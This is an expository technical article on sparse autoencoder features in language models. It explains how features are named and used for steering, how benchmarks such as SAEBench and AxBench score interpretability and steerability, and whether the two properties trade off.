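# Interpretability and steerability of sparse features: how each is measured, and whether one costs the other

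## What sparse features are, and what it means to name one or steer with one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few recurring patterns, which researchers call features. Most SAEs are applied to language models, where features can be used to read the model's internal activity or to change its output. For example, if a feature is active on legal text and little else, an observer can use its activity to tell when the model has detected legal text. Strengthening or removing the feature changes the text the model produces. A feature is interpretable to the extent that people, or other models, can name what it responds to. It is steerable to the extent that changing it reliably shifts the output in the intended way. Early SAE researchers expected the two properties to go together. Later measurements cast doubt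 on this, and it is now an open question whether improving one worsens the other.

### Activations and the search for cleaner units

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer takes in the vector at each token's position and adds its result to that vector. This running total, passed from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream. The values at any point in the network are called activations. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

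To understand what an activation vector represents, researchers have to break it into parts. The obvious parts are the network's neurons, but these proved hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition: a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, but only a few at a time, can give each concept its own direction in activation space, with some interference between them. If so, the meaningful units are directions that span many neurons, and researchers have to find them. Two papers in late 2026 challenged the picture of neurons as mixtures of unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October) estimated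 that most neurons in a modern language model have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

### How an SAE builds its dictionary

Call the activation vector $h$. An SAE has an encoder, which turns $h$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

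$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = b + Dz = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $z_i$ says how strongly feature $i$ is present. The vector $d_i$, a column of $D$, is the feature's decoder direction: what the feature adds to the reconstruction for each unit of activation. The full set of features is the dictionary. Training leaves the language model frozen and adjusts the SAE to minimise

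$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

averaged over millions or billions of activation vectors. The squared term penalises bad reconstruction. The other term penalises total activation, which pushes most of the $z_i$ to exactly zero. (The decoder directions have to keep a fixed length, or the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking its activations and growing its directions.)

The main choices in training an SAE are the sparsity weight $\lambda$ and the dictionary's width. Raising $\lambda$ lowers L0, the average number of features active on a token, but worsens the reconstruction. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of features per token, which sets L0 directly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied $\lambda$ and found a smooth tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy,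 with no bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists.

A dictionary's width is its total number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction with 4,096 features, and 94.5% with 131,072. Wider dictionaries also split concepts into more specific features. One of the larger ones had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Features are therefore specific to the dictionary they come from, and their names may be broad or narrow depending on its width.

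Neither term of the loss measures whether a feature can be named. Two dictionaries that rebuild $h$ equally well with the same total activation score the same, even if one lines up with concepts people have words for and the other with nothing anyone could describe. The loss doesn't measure effects on the model's output either. Training never runs the rest of the network, so a direction that later layers don't use counts as much as one they depend on. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because effects on the output had played no part in finding the features and so could serve as an independent check on them. Cunningham and colleagues, who worried more about what the reconstruction lost, suggested that future SAEs might minimise the change in the model's output instead. Under the standard loss, interpretability and steerability are both by-products, and training does not tie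 one to the other.

### Reading a feature and writing with it

To interpret a feature, say number 2,187 in an invented dictionary, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE, records $z_{2187}$ at every token, and collects the passages where it is high. If these include "cast on 40 stitches", "purl two together" and "repeat rows 3 to 6", the researcher labels the feature "knitting instructions". A careful researcher also checks passages where the feature is only weakly active, since these may be about something else.

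Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% at high activations and 25% where the feature was barely active. A label based only on the top examples would have described the feature's strong activations well and its weak ones badly.

Writing with feature 2,187 means editing $h$ while the model runs. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the decoder direction, usually at every token:

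$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_{2187}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. If the label is a good guide to the effect, a model asked about the weather should start bringing up yarn. The best-known demonstration of this kind is Anthropic's from 2024, which used a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. A closely related method pins the feature's activation at a chosen value, such as the highest ever observed. Ablation sets $z_{2187}$ to zero or to its average.

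Steering and ablation can easily lead to different conclusions about the same feature. In a conversation about tax, ablating the knitting feature to zero does nothing because it is already at zero, while steering with it may have a large effect. Even where the feature is active, ablating it may change little if other features carry the same information.

There is also a shortcut, called the logit lens, that doesn't require running the model. Multiplying $d_{2187}$ by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the decoder direction went straight to the output. We would hope to find "yarn" and "stitch" near the top. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for many individual features, lists the highest-scoring tokens for each. For one feature at layer 8 of a model, they are "liness" and "clean".

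The shortcut leaves out what later layers would do to the vector, and much of what it returns is noise. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start, they found a matching Arabic feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the first one's, but the two features' logit scores correlated at only 0.23. Arabic characters scored high for both features, but the correlation was low because the scores of the thousands of irrelevant tokens were close to random.

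### Keeping the reconstruction error

An SAE never reconstructs $h$ perfectly. Suppose the researcher ablates the knitting feature by encoding $h$, setting one entry of $z$ to zero, decoding, and passing the result to the next layer. This removes the feature along with everything in $h$ that the SAE failed to capture, so the researcher could mistake the effect of the reconstruction error for the effect of the feature.

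That second loss can be large. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with their SAE's reconstruction, without editing any features. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. A researcher who ablated the knitting feature and compared the result with the original model would have wrongly attributed that increase to the ablation.

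The remedy is to carry the error along. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, set it out as follows. Write $e = h - (b + Dz)$ for what the SAE missed. Change the feature activations from $z$ to $z'$, decode, and add $e$ back:

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

The bias and the error cancel, leaving only the intended change. With no edit ($z' = z$), the formula returns $h$ exactly, whereas the careless method returns $\hat h$. Ablating a single feature to zero gives $h' = h - z_i d_i$, the edit Bricken and colleagues used. Steering by adding $\alpha d_i$ to $h$ already has this form.

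Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the formula may still give a vector the model would never produce by itself, and they recommend comparing the edit with edits of the same size in other directions. That comparison matters a good deal when the steering coefficient is large, because a hard push in almost any direction will disturb a model somehow.

### The expectation that names and effects would agree

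The 2023 papers treated detecting a feature and steering with it as operations on the same object. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a decomposition would be useful if people could say when each feature is active and what changing it does downstream, and if the two accounts were consistent. They also hoped it would let people change a network's behaviour predictably by changing feature values. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for their encoder and decoder, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature and the direction that defines it to be "the same or highly similar". They end their abstract by hoping for greater "transparency and steerability".

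When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script, and when they pinned features at high values, the model wrote text that matched the labels. One of Cunningham and colleagues' features was active almost only on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowered the logit of "s", the letter that follows an apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. Because this feature detects one token and promotes another, someone who had read only the label "apostrophes" might have wrongly expected steering to produce apostrophes.

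These examples show that a feature's name and its effect can agree, but the early evidence on how often they do was thinner. Bricken and colleagues said they had picked the features in their detailed studies for ease of analysis. Their model also had only one layer, so a feature's effect on the logits was close to linear and no later layer could transform it. They warned that their results might carry over less well to deeper models.

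They ran one broader test, in which a language model read a feature's description, written from the texts that activated it, and judged which tokens the feature promotes. It was right 74% of the time, against 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. The names were therefore informative about effects but left a good deal out, even in the setting where agreement should be easiest. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model using separate encoder and decoder weights, found that a feature's encoder and decoder directions were only moderately alike, with a median cosine similarity of 0.5 (1 would mean identical). He attributed this to their different jobs, since the encoder direction has to distinguish a feature from similar ones, while the decoder direction has to represent it.

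### An earlier warning from image classifiers

Doubts about easily named units are older than SAEs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units people liked to display, those that respond to a single class of image, matter more to a network than the rest. They gave each unit a selectivity index,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

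where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average over all the others. A unit that fires equally for every class scores 0, and one that fires for a single class scores 1. Then they set units to zero and measured how much the network's test loss rose.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage from ablating it. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, nearly all of it due to the early layers. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more harm than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that explain a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

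This is little more than a warning by analogy for SAE features. Morcos and colleagues studied neurons, and they noted that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features in general. They also measured importance by total loss, which is quite different from steerability, since a unit that controlled one class perfectly and affected nothing else would barely change that loss. Ablating units one at a time can hide their importance, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) explains, because removing any one of several units that carry the same information looks harmless. In that paper, Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks did not need selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them worse. With SAE features too, how clearly one responds and how much it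 matters need to be measured separately.

### Three readings of "trade-off"

Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same separation for SAEs. They distinguish three outcomes: whether a description of a feature predicts its behaviour, whether the feature belongs to the model's own computation, and whether it is useful for a task. These may agree, but their definitions don't require it. If interpretability and steerability don't always go together, "trade-off" could mean any of three things.

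A claimed trade-off between interpretability and steerability could mean that whatever makes a feature or a dictionary easier to name makes it worse for steering. Scores for the two properties would then correlate negatively, and a method that raised one would tend to lower the other. The claim could also mean that the two are only weakly associated, with a correlation near zero. A good name would then be weak evidence of control but would not reduce it, and a search could still find features that have both. Or the claim could mean only that selecting on one score misses possible gains on the other.

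Selection loss can occur even when interpretability and steerability are positively correlated, so it doesn't show that the two are opposed. Suppose both scores are measured in standard deviations from their averages and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Features chosen for an interpretability score of $k$ will then have an average steerability of $\rho k$. If $k = 2$, their average steerability is −0.6 when $\rho = -0.3$, 0 when $\rho = 0$, and 0.6 when $\rho = 0.3$. In the last case, the chosen features steer better than average, but still 1.4 below features chosen for a steerability score of 2. This shortfall disappears only when $\rho = 1$.

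A finding that the best-named features are not the best for steering is therefore compatible with all three readings. The sign and size of the correlation narrow the possibilities, but only if it is clear whether the study compares dictionaries or features within one dictionary, since a pattern across dictionaries may not hold within one. Even a clearly negative correlation doesn't show whether improving one property damages the other or a third factor, such as L0, affects both. To find out, researchers need to train or prune a dictionary to improve one property and measure how the other changes.

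## How interpretability and steerability are scored

How much we can learn from a correlation between interpretability and steerability depends on how well each is scored. Most studies score interpretability by giving a language model a description of a feature and asking it to predict which texts activate the feature. They score steerability by adding the feature's decoder direction and having a language model rate the resulting text. Choices in both procedures affect how closely we should expect the scores to agree.

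### Scoring a feature by the texts that activate it

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran eight quality tests on more than 200 dictionaries in *SAEBench*, which has become the standard test suite for SAEs. One is an automated interpretability score. To compute it, they sample 1,000 features from a dictionary, leaving out any that never activate, and collect passages for each. Some are the passages where the feature is most active, and others are drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, reads these passages with the active tokens marked and writes a description of the feature.

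The model then gets 14 new passages, unmarked and shuffled. Ten are random, two are among those that activate the feature most strongly, and two come from the weighted draw. Using only the description, the model predicts which passages activate the feature, and the score is the fraction of the 14 it classifies correctly. Suppose the invented knitting feature from the previous section has the description "knitting instructions". If the model picks out three of the four knitting passages and rejects all ten random ones, the feature scores 13/14, or 0.93.

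The useful range of this scale is narrower than 0 to 1, because a judge that always answered "no" would score 10/14, or 0.71, if none of the random passages activated the feature. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average of 0.839 for a widely used dictionary of 65,000 features trained on the small open model Gemma-2-2B. A judge that rejected every random passage but recognised only half of the active ones would score slightly higher, at 0.86.

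The procedure doesn't use the model's output, so the knitting feature would still score 0.93 for interpretability even if steering with it produced recipes or had no effect.

Weak activations hardly affect the score either, because two of the four active passages are the strongest available and the other two are likely to be strong. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested descriptions on passages from each tenth of the activation range. Their two main tests were detection, which is identifying the passages that activate the feature, much as in SAEBench, and fuzzing, which is judging whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate it. For one feature, a description written from the top examples mentioned only buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, and scored 0.74 on detection.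 A description written from the whole range added "buff" and "Buffy", and scored 0.93. A test restricted to strong activations could easily have missed this difference.

Sampling examples from the whole activation range can also produce a poor description. For a feature that responds most strongly to food and leftovers, this method produced a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection, barely above chance. The description based on the top examples scored 0.89.

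Descriptions that are too broad can also score well. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so ten random passages will rarely include a closely related passage that doesn't activate the feature. For example, "crafts and hobbies" is too broad a description of the knitting feature, which is inactive on woodwork, but a judge using it would still accept the knitting passages and reject nearly all the random ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for harder counterexamples among passages that activate features with similar decoder directions.

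Fuzzing and detection scores partly match human judgments of how good a description is. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions against the texts, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. But the two scores can differ widely for a single feature. The description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because it identified the right kind of word but was too vague about the contexts.

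### Scoring a feature by what steering produces

The usual measure of steerability is the steering score from *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues. They took 500 feature descriptions from Neuronpedia for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each description, they sampled ten instructions from a standard set and ran each instruction with 14 steering coefficients, all multiples of the feature's highest recorded activation. Each feature therefore has 140 responses of up to 128 tokens.

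A language model then rates every response 0, 1 or 2 on three separate questions: whether the concept in the description is present, whether the response is related to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. Wu and colleagues tried a single combined question, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added fluency because a model could otherwise do well by producing relevant fragments that make no sense to a reader. The score for a response is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

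$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{i} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

where $c$, $i$ and $f$ are the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, and $S = 0$ if any of them is zero. A response with concept 2, instruction 1 and fluency 1 scores $3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2$. One with concept 2, instruction 2 and fluency 0 scores zero, although the ordinary average of its ratings is the same, 1.33.

Since the ratings are whole numbers, the lowest possible score above zero is 1. The steering score is therefore close to a success rate. Wu and colleagues report an average of 0.165 for SAE features, so at most about one response in six got a nonzero rating on all three questions.

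The coefficient makes a large difference, so it is chosen separately for each feature. Responses to five of the ten instructions are used to pick the best of 14 coefficients, and responses to the other five, at that coefficient, give the final score. Using the same instructions for both steps would bias the score upward, because the highest of 14 noisy averages would look good even if all the coefficients worked equally well. The split removes this bias, but the procedure may still pick a poor coefficient because it bases the choice on only five instructions.

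In one of their published examples, they steered with a feature labelled "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and asked the model to explain natural selection. At four times the feature's highest activation, the model described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees. The judge gave the response 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, which again gives an overall score of 1.2. For the instruction rating, the judge is asked only whether the response is on topic, so a response that is nonsense as biology can still get a point. Another steering method, given the same concept and instruction, produced a string of disconnected words, which the judge rated 1, 0 and 0, for an overall score of zero.

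The judge checks the steered output for the concept described in the feature's label, which is based on texts that activate the feature. If a feature reliably produces something its label doesn't mention, it will score close to zero. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to labels, which tended to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) supports this explanation. After Jørgensen and Hansen chose and labelled features with a supervised pipeline, the SAEs came close to LoRA, a common finetuning method, on the same benchmark. A low steering score may therefore result from the label or the method of choosing the feature, as well as from the feature itself.

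### Four meanings of steerability

Researchers use "steerability" for at least four things: how much a feature changes the output, whether the change matches the feature's label, whether it is the same on different prompts, and what it costs in coefficient or lost quality. A feature can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose that the knitting feature responds only to knitting patterns, but that its decoder direction promotes short, numbered instructions of any kind. With invented results, the tests might come out like this:

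| Meaning | Test | Result for the knitting feature |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | Change in next-token probabilities | Large, even at a modest coefficient |
| Match to label | Responses in which a judge finds knitting | 2 of 10; most are recipes or assembly guides |
| Consistency | Prompts on which the same effect appears | 9 of 10 give numbered steps |
| Cost | Coefficient needed, and quality at that coefficient | Works at twice the highest activation; text stays fluent |

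This feature gives strong, consistent control over something other than knitting, with few side effects. Relabelling it "step-by-step instructions" would let it pass the matching test too, with no change to the feature itself.

The steering score combines the match to the label with the loss of quality. It reflects consistency only through the average, and because the procedure searches for the best coefficient, it doesn't measure how hard that coefficient was to find. A feature that works at ten of the 14 coefficients can score the same as one that works at only one. Wu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient always lowered the instruction rating, for every method. In earlier layers, the concept rating rose and then fell as the coefficient increased.

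Other measures each capture one sense of steerability. The output score measures how much amplifying a feature promotes the tokens its decoder direction favours, whatever the feature's label. The minimum steering coefficient measures how strong the steering must be to produce the intended effect. Some scores for image models are based on how much steering changes the labels the model assigns to a picture.

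SAEBench includes an intervention test, RAVEL, which measures whether an edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone. For example, the researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and copies some of Tokyo's feature activations to Paris. Ideally, the model then outputs Japan as Paris's country but still outputs French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others. A trained mask selects the features to copy, possibly many at once, without using their names.

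With these tests, Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often helps interpretability, while RAVEL scores tend to be better at higher L0, even above 400, where the usual range is 20 to 200. They suspect that very sparse dictionaries must combine several concepts in each active feature. This trade-off between the two scores appears across dictionaries and may not hold within one. RAVEL also measures something quite different from steering with one named feature.

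### Describing a feature by its effects

Researchers tried to measure naming and control together before these benchmarks existed. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that neurons often lacked causal influence over the concepts in their descriptions. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used a task that researchers already understood in detail, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to" with the right name. Because they knew what information the model uses, they could build a reference dictionary with supervision and compare SAEs with it. Karvonen and colleagues note that the method is hard to extend because it requires such knowledge of every task.

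*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) mainly aimed to compare ways of steering, but it also evaluated descriptions by their downstream effects on the model. Wu and colleagues list it among several papers that found that steering methods, including SAEs, give control over the model but degrade its other capabilities.

Paulo and colleagues took a different approach and scored how easy it is to describe a feature's effect. They start with passages that activate the feature, cut each one off at the first active token, and let the model continue it for up to eight tokens, with and without the feature's decoder direction added. To get a description, they show a language model which next tokens the intervention makes more likely on ten of the passages. Another language model then estimates how probable this description is, given the text that follows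 each of the other 30. If $z$ is the description, the intervention score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

The score is high when the steered text makes the description much easier to guess. Steering hard enough can make a model repeat one word forever, which is easy to describe, so each feature's coefficient is adjusted until the next-token probabilities have moved by the same set amount. This amount is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Trained features scored higher than features from a random SAE, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones.

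In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose activating texts were harder to describe tended to have effects that were easier to describe. One feature had no simple description of its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6, but activating it made the model write words related to reputation. It was active in varied contexts where such words were likely to come next.

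This is some of the most direct evidence that the two properties conflict, but it is weak. The correlation was small in early layers, because few features there had effects that anyone could describe. It was also small in layer 41, near the end of the model, for reasons Paulo and colleagues could not identify. The two scores also rate different descriptions of the same feature, one written from its inputs and the other from its effects, so the correlation doesn't show that steering with well-named features fails to produce the effects their names suggest.

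In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) put every feature description through an input test and an output test. They compared descriptions based on the texts that activate the feature, the tokens its decoder direction promotes under the logit lens, and the tokens that become more likely when they amplify the feature.

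For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the second five. For the output test, the model containing the feature continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" while steered with that feature and, separately, with each of two random features. A judge then picks which of the three sets of text fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

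Across thousands of SAE features and neurons from four models, descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and those based on effects usually did better on the output test. The differences were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the sources worked best. For Gemma-2 features, it improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

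Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the descriptions of 100 features themselves, comparing the logit-lens description of each with the one from activating texts. The two were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the logit-lens description was a more general version of the other, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. One such feature responds to competition in business and finance and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". For the remaining 13%, the two had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement among features in general is probably lower.

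### How much of the gap comes from the definition

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested different descriptions of the same features, which helps to separate bad labels from bad features. If a description based on a feature's effects passes the output test and one based on its inputs fails, the input-based description is at fault. By this measure, a good part of the gap between interpretability and steerability comes from describing features only by their inputs.

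Even with the best descriptions, the judge picked the right text only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream, and 45 to 50% for features in the MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. If the judge guesses whenever it sees no match, it found a real match for about half of the residual stream features and about a fifth to a quarter of the MLP features. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call fairly noisy. Others may involve features whose effects are hard to put into words, such as those that track position in a text.

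Input-based scoring also leaves out some features. SAEBench skips features that never activate on its sample of text, and in some Gemma-2 dictionaries these "dead" features make up as much as 29% of the total, according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues. They wrote new prompts using the tokens that such features promote, and these prompts activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Many of the features that activated were easy to describe by their effects.

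Defining interpretability by a feature's effects would close much of the gap between interpretability and steerability, but partly because of the definition itself. If someone names a feature after the text it produces when amplified, amplifying it should produce text that fits the name. Anyone monitoring a model through its features needs to know what activates them, and the early hope for SAEs was that this knowledge would also predict what steering does. To test that, researchers have to describe features by what activates them and measure the effects of steering separately.

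### How far to trust the scores

Both scores depend on a language model's judgments, but this adds little noise to the automated interpretability score for a whole dictionary. Chanin scored one dictionary five times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation was 0.004. Differences between dictionaries of less than 0.016 are unreliable if each has been scored only once. Scores for individual features are much coarser, since a single wrong answer out of 14 changes the result by 0.07. The steering score has a similar problem, because each feature's final result depends on five responses and the judge's answers are partly random.

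A repeatable score may still fail to distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of one SAE design, three times each. Only seven of the 34 measures he tried reliably distinguished the versions. These included RAVEL's combined score but not the automated interpretability score. He also checked other SAEBench tests on artificial data, where the correct features were known, but he couldn't check automated interpretability this way because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

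Noise matters for the trade-off question because it hides correlations. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the expected correlation is

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores' reliabilities, meaning the share of each score's variation that reflects real differences between features. With reliabilities of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.3. A weak correlation may therefore understate a stronger one, although independent noise can't be expected to turn a positive correlation negative. Errors in labels push the other way. If a study uses the same label for both tests, a bad label lowers both scores, which makes interpretability and steerability look more closely linked than they are.

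An SAE may also score well without having learned anything meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with part of the network held at or near random values. One version fixed the decoder directions at random, so training could change only which inputs activated each feature. Another fixed the encoder directions instead. A third let the decoder directions move, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

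These handicapped SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Their automated interpretability score, from a single run, was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. Their accuracy at detecting known concepts from a few features was 0.69, compared with 0.72. On RAVEL, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current tests can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

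That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that random features pass the tests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with some unrelated target. That is high in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. Even with a fixed decoder, the encoder can learn to activate each feature on texts that have something in common. When Paulo and colleagues tested a completely untrained SAE, its median detection score was 0.54, close to guessing, compared with 0.74 for a trained one.

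The version with fixed random decoder directions is the most relevant to steerability, because steering adds a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations. RAVEL is a lenient test of this version, because an edit that changes many features at once might succeed even if none of their directions means anything by itself. The AxBench steering score would be a harder test because it depends on one direction at a time, but Korznikov and colleagues did not include it.

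## Why what a feature responds to need not predict what it does

A feature's interpretability and steerability can differ even when both are scored correctly. In a simple linear system, a signal can be perfectly readable even though steering with it has no effect.

### Filters and patterns

The problem is familiar from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two sensors. One picks up a brain signal $s$ mixed with noise $n$, such as a heartbeat, and the other picks up only the noise:

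$$x = (s + n,\; n)$$

Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so $w^\top x = s$ with $w = (1, -1)$. But if the signal rises by 1 and the noise stays the same, the data change by $a = (1, 0)$, because the second sensor doesn't register the signal. Haufe and colleagues call $w$ a filter and $a$ a pattern.

Someone who read the filter's weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that the signal was present at both sensors. A surgeon who made this mistake could cut the wrong tissue. Using the filter's weights to change the signal would also appear to change the noise, because adding $(1, -1)$ to the data gives readings that would normally mean the signal had risen by 2 and the noise had fallen by 1.

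For a single filter, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data. If $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated, $\Sigma_x w = (\mathrm{Var}(s), 0)$, which gives $a = (1, 0)$ as expected. Haufe and colleagues note that a filter's weights can stand in for the pattern only if the sensors are uncorrelated, and that this is hardly ever true of real recordings.

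In an SAE, each encoder row is a filter and each decoder direction is a pattern. This fits Nanda's finding that a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are only moderately similar. Steering adds the decoder direction, so it already avoids the mistake of treating a filter as a pattern.

Using the decoder solves only part of the problem, because a pattern describes how a feature shows up in the activations but not what later layers do with them. In the example, $(1, -1)$ reads the signal perfectly and $(1, 0)$ is its correct pattern, but adding $(1, 0)$ has no effect on the output if the next layer uses only the second entry of $x$. If the next layer computes $x_1 - x_2$ instead, the same edit has its full effect. The activations are identical in the two cases, so the feature would get the same name and the same automated interpretability score.

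### What natural text leaves open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, turn this into a general result. Let $H$ be the model's activations at one layer, with the vectors for all tokens but the first joined into one long vector. Let $F(H)$ be the output of interest, which in their experiments is the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention replaces $H$ with $H + \Delta(H)$, where $\Delta(H)$ is the edit. Its intervention attribution is

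$$a(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

averaged over prompts. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how fast the output changes as each entry of $H$ increases. Multiplying it by the edit estimates the edit's effect, on the assumption that the output changes in a straight line. Researchers can get the gradient for a prompt from a single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses.

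Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, while ablation makes an edit that depends on the feature's activation. Because the attribution is an average, it can be zero for a feature that raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others.

Without gradients, activations and outputs on natural prompts may not be enough to estimate the attribution. Suppose a model has two activation entries that are always equal on these prompts, $H = (X, X)$, and an output that always equals $X$. The output could be $x_1$, $x_2$, their average, or $3x_2 - 2x_1$. These functions agree on every natural prompt, so no amount of natural data can determine which one the model computes. Yet steering by one unit along $(1, 0)$ changes them by 1, 0, ½ and −2 respectively.

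Proposition 1 of the paper extends this to any number of dimensions. Let $V$ be the span of the differences between natural activations, which contains every direction in which they vary. Let $\bar u = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(H)]$ be the average edit, and suppose part of it lies outside $V$. Choose any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any natural activation $x_1$, and define an alternative output function:

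$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

On natural activations, $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and $F_\zeta$ agrees with $F$. But the gradient of $F_\zeta$ differs from that of $F$ by $\zeta$, which changes the attribution to $a(\Delta) + \bar u^\top \zeta$. We can choose $\zeta$ to make this any number. Statistics based only on natural activations and outputs are therefore compatible with a large effect, no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. These statistics include correlations, differences between group averages and automated interpretability scores.

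How much this matters in practice depends on how much of the edit lies outside $V$. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts with the same task, answer and length, and found that in the median case more than 99.9% of a steering edit lay outside the span of its group. Much of this is because the groups were small. None had more than eleven prompts, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions in a space of thousands, and almost any direction would have been outside it. Activations from a large and varied body of text might span the whole space, and then the proposition would no longer apply.

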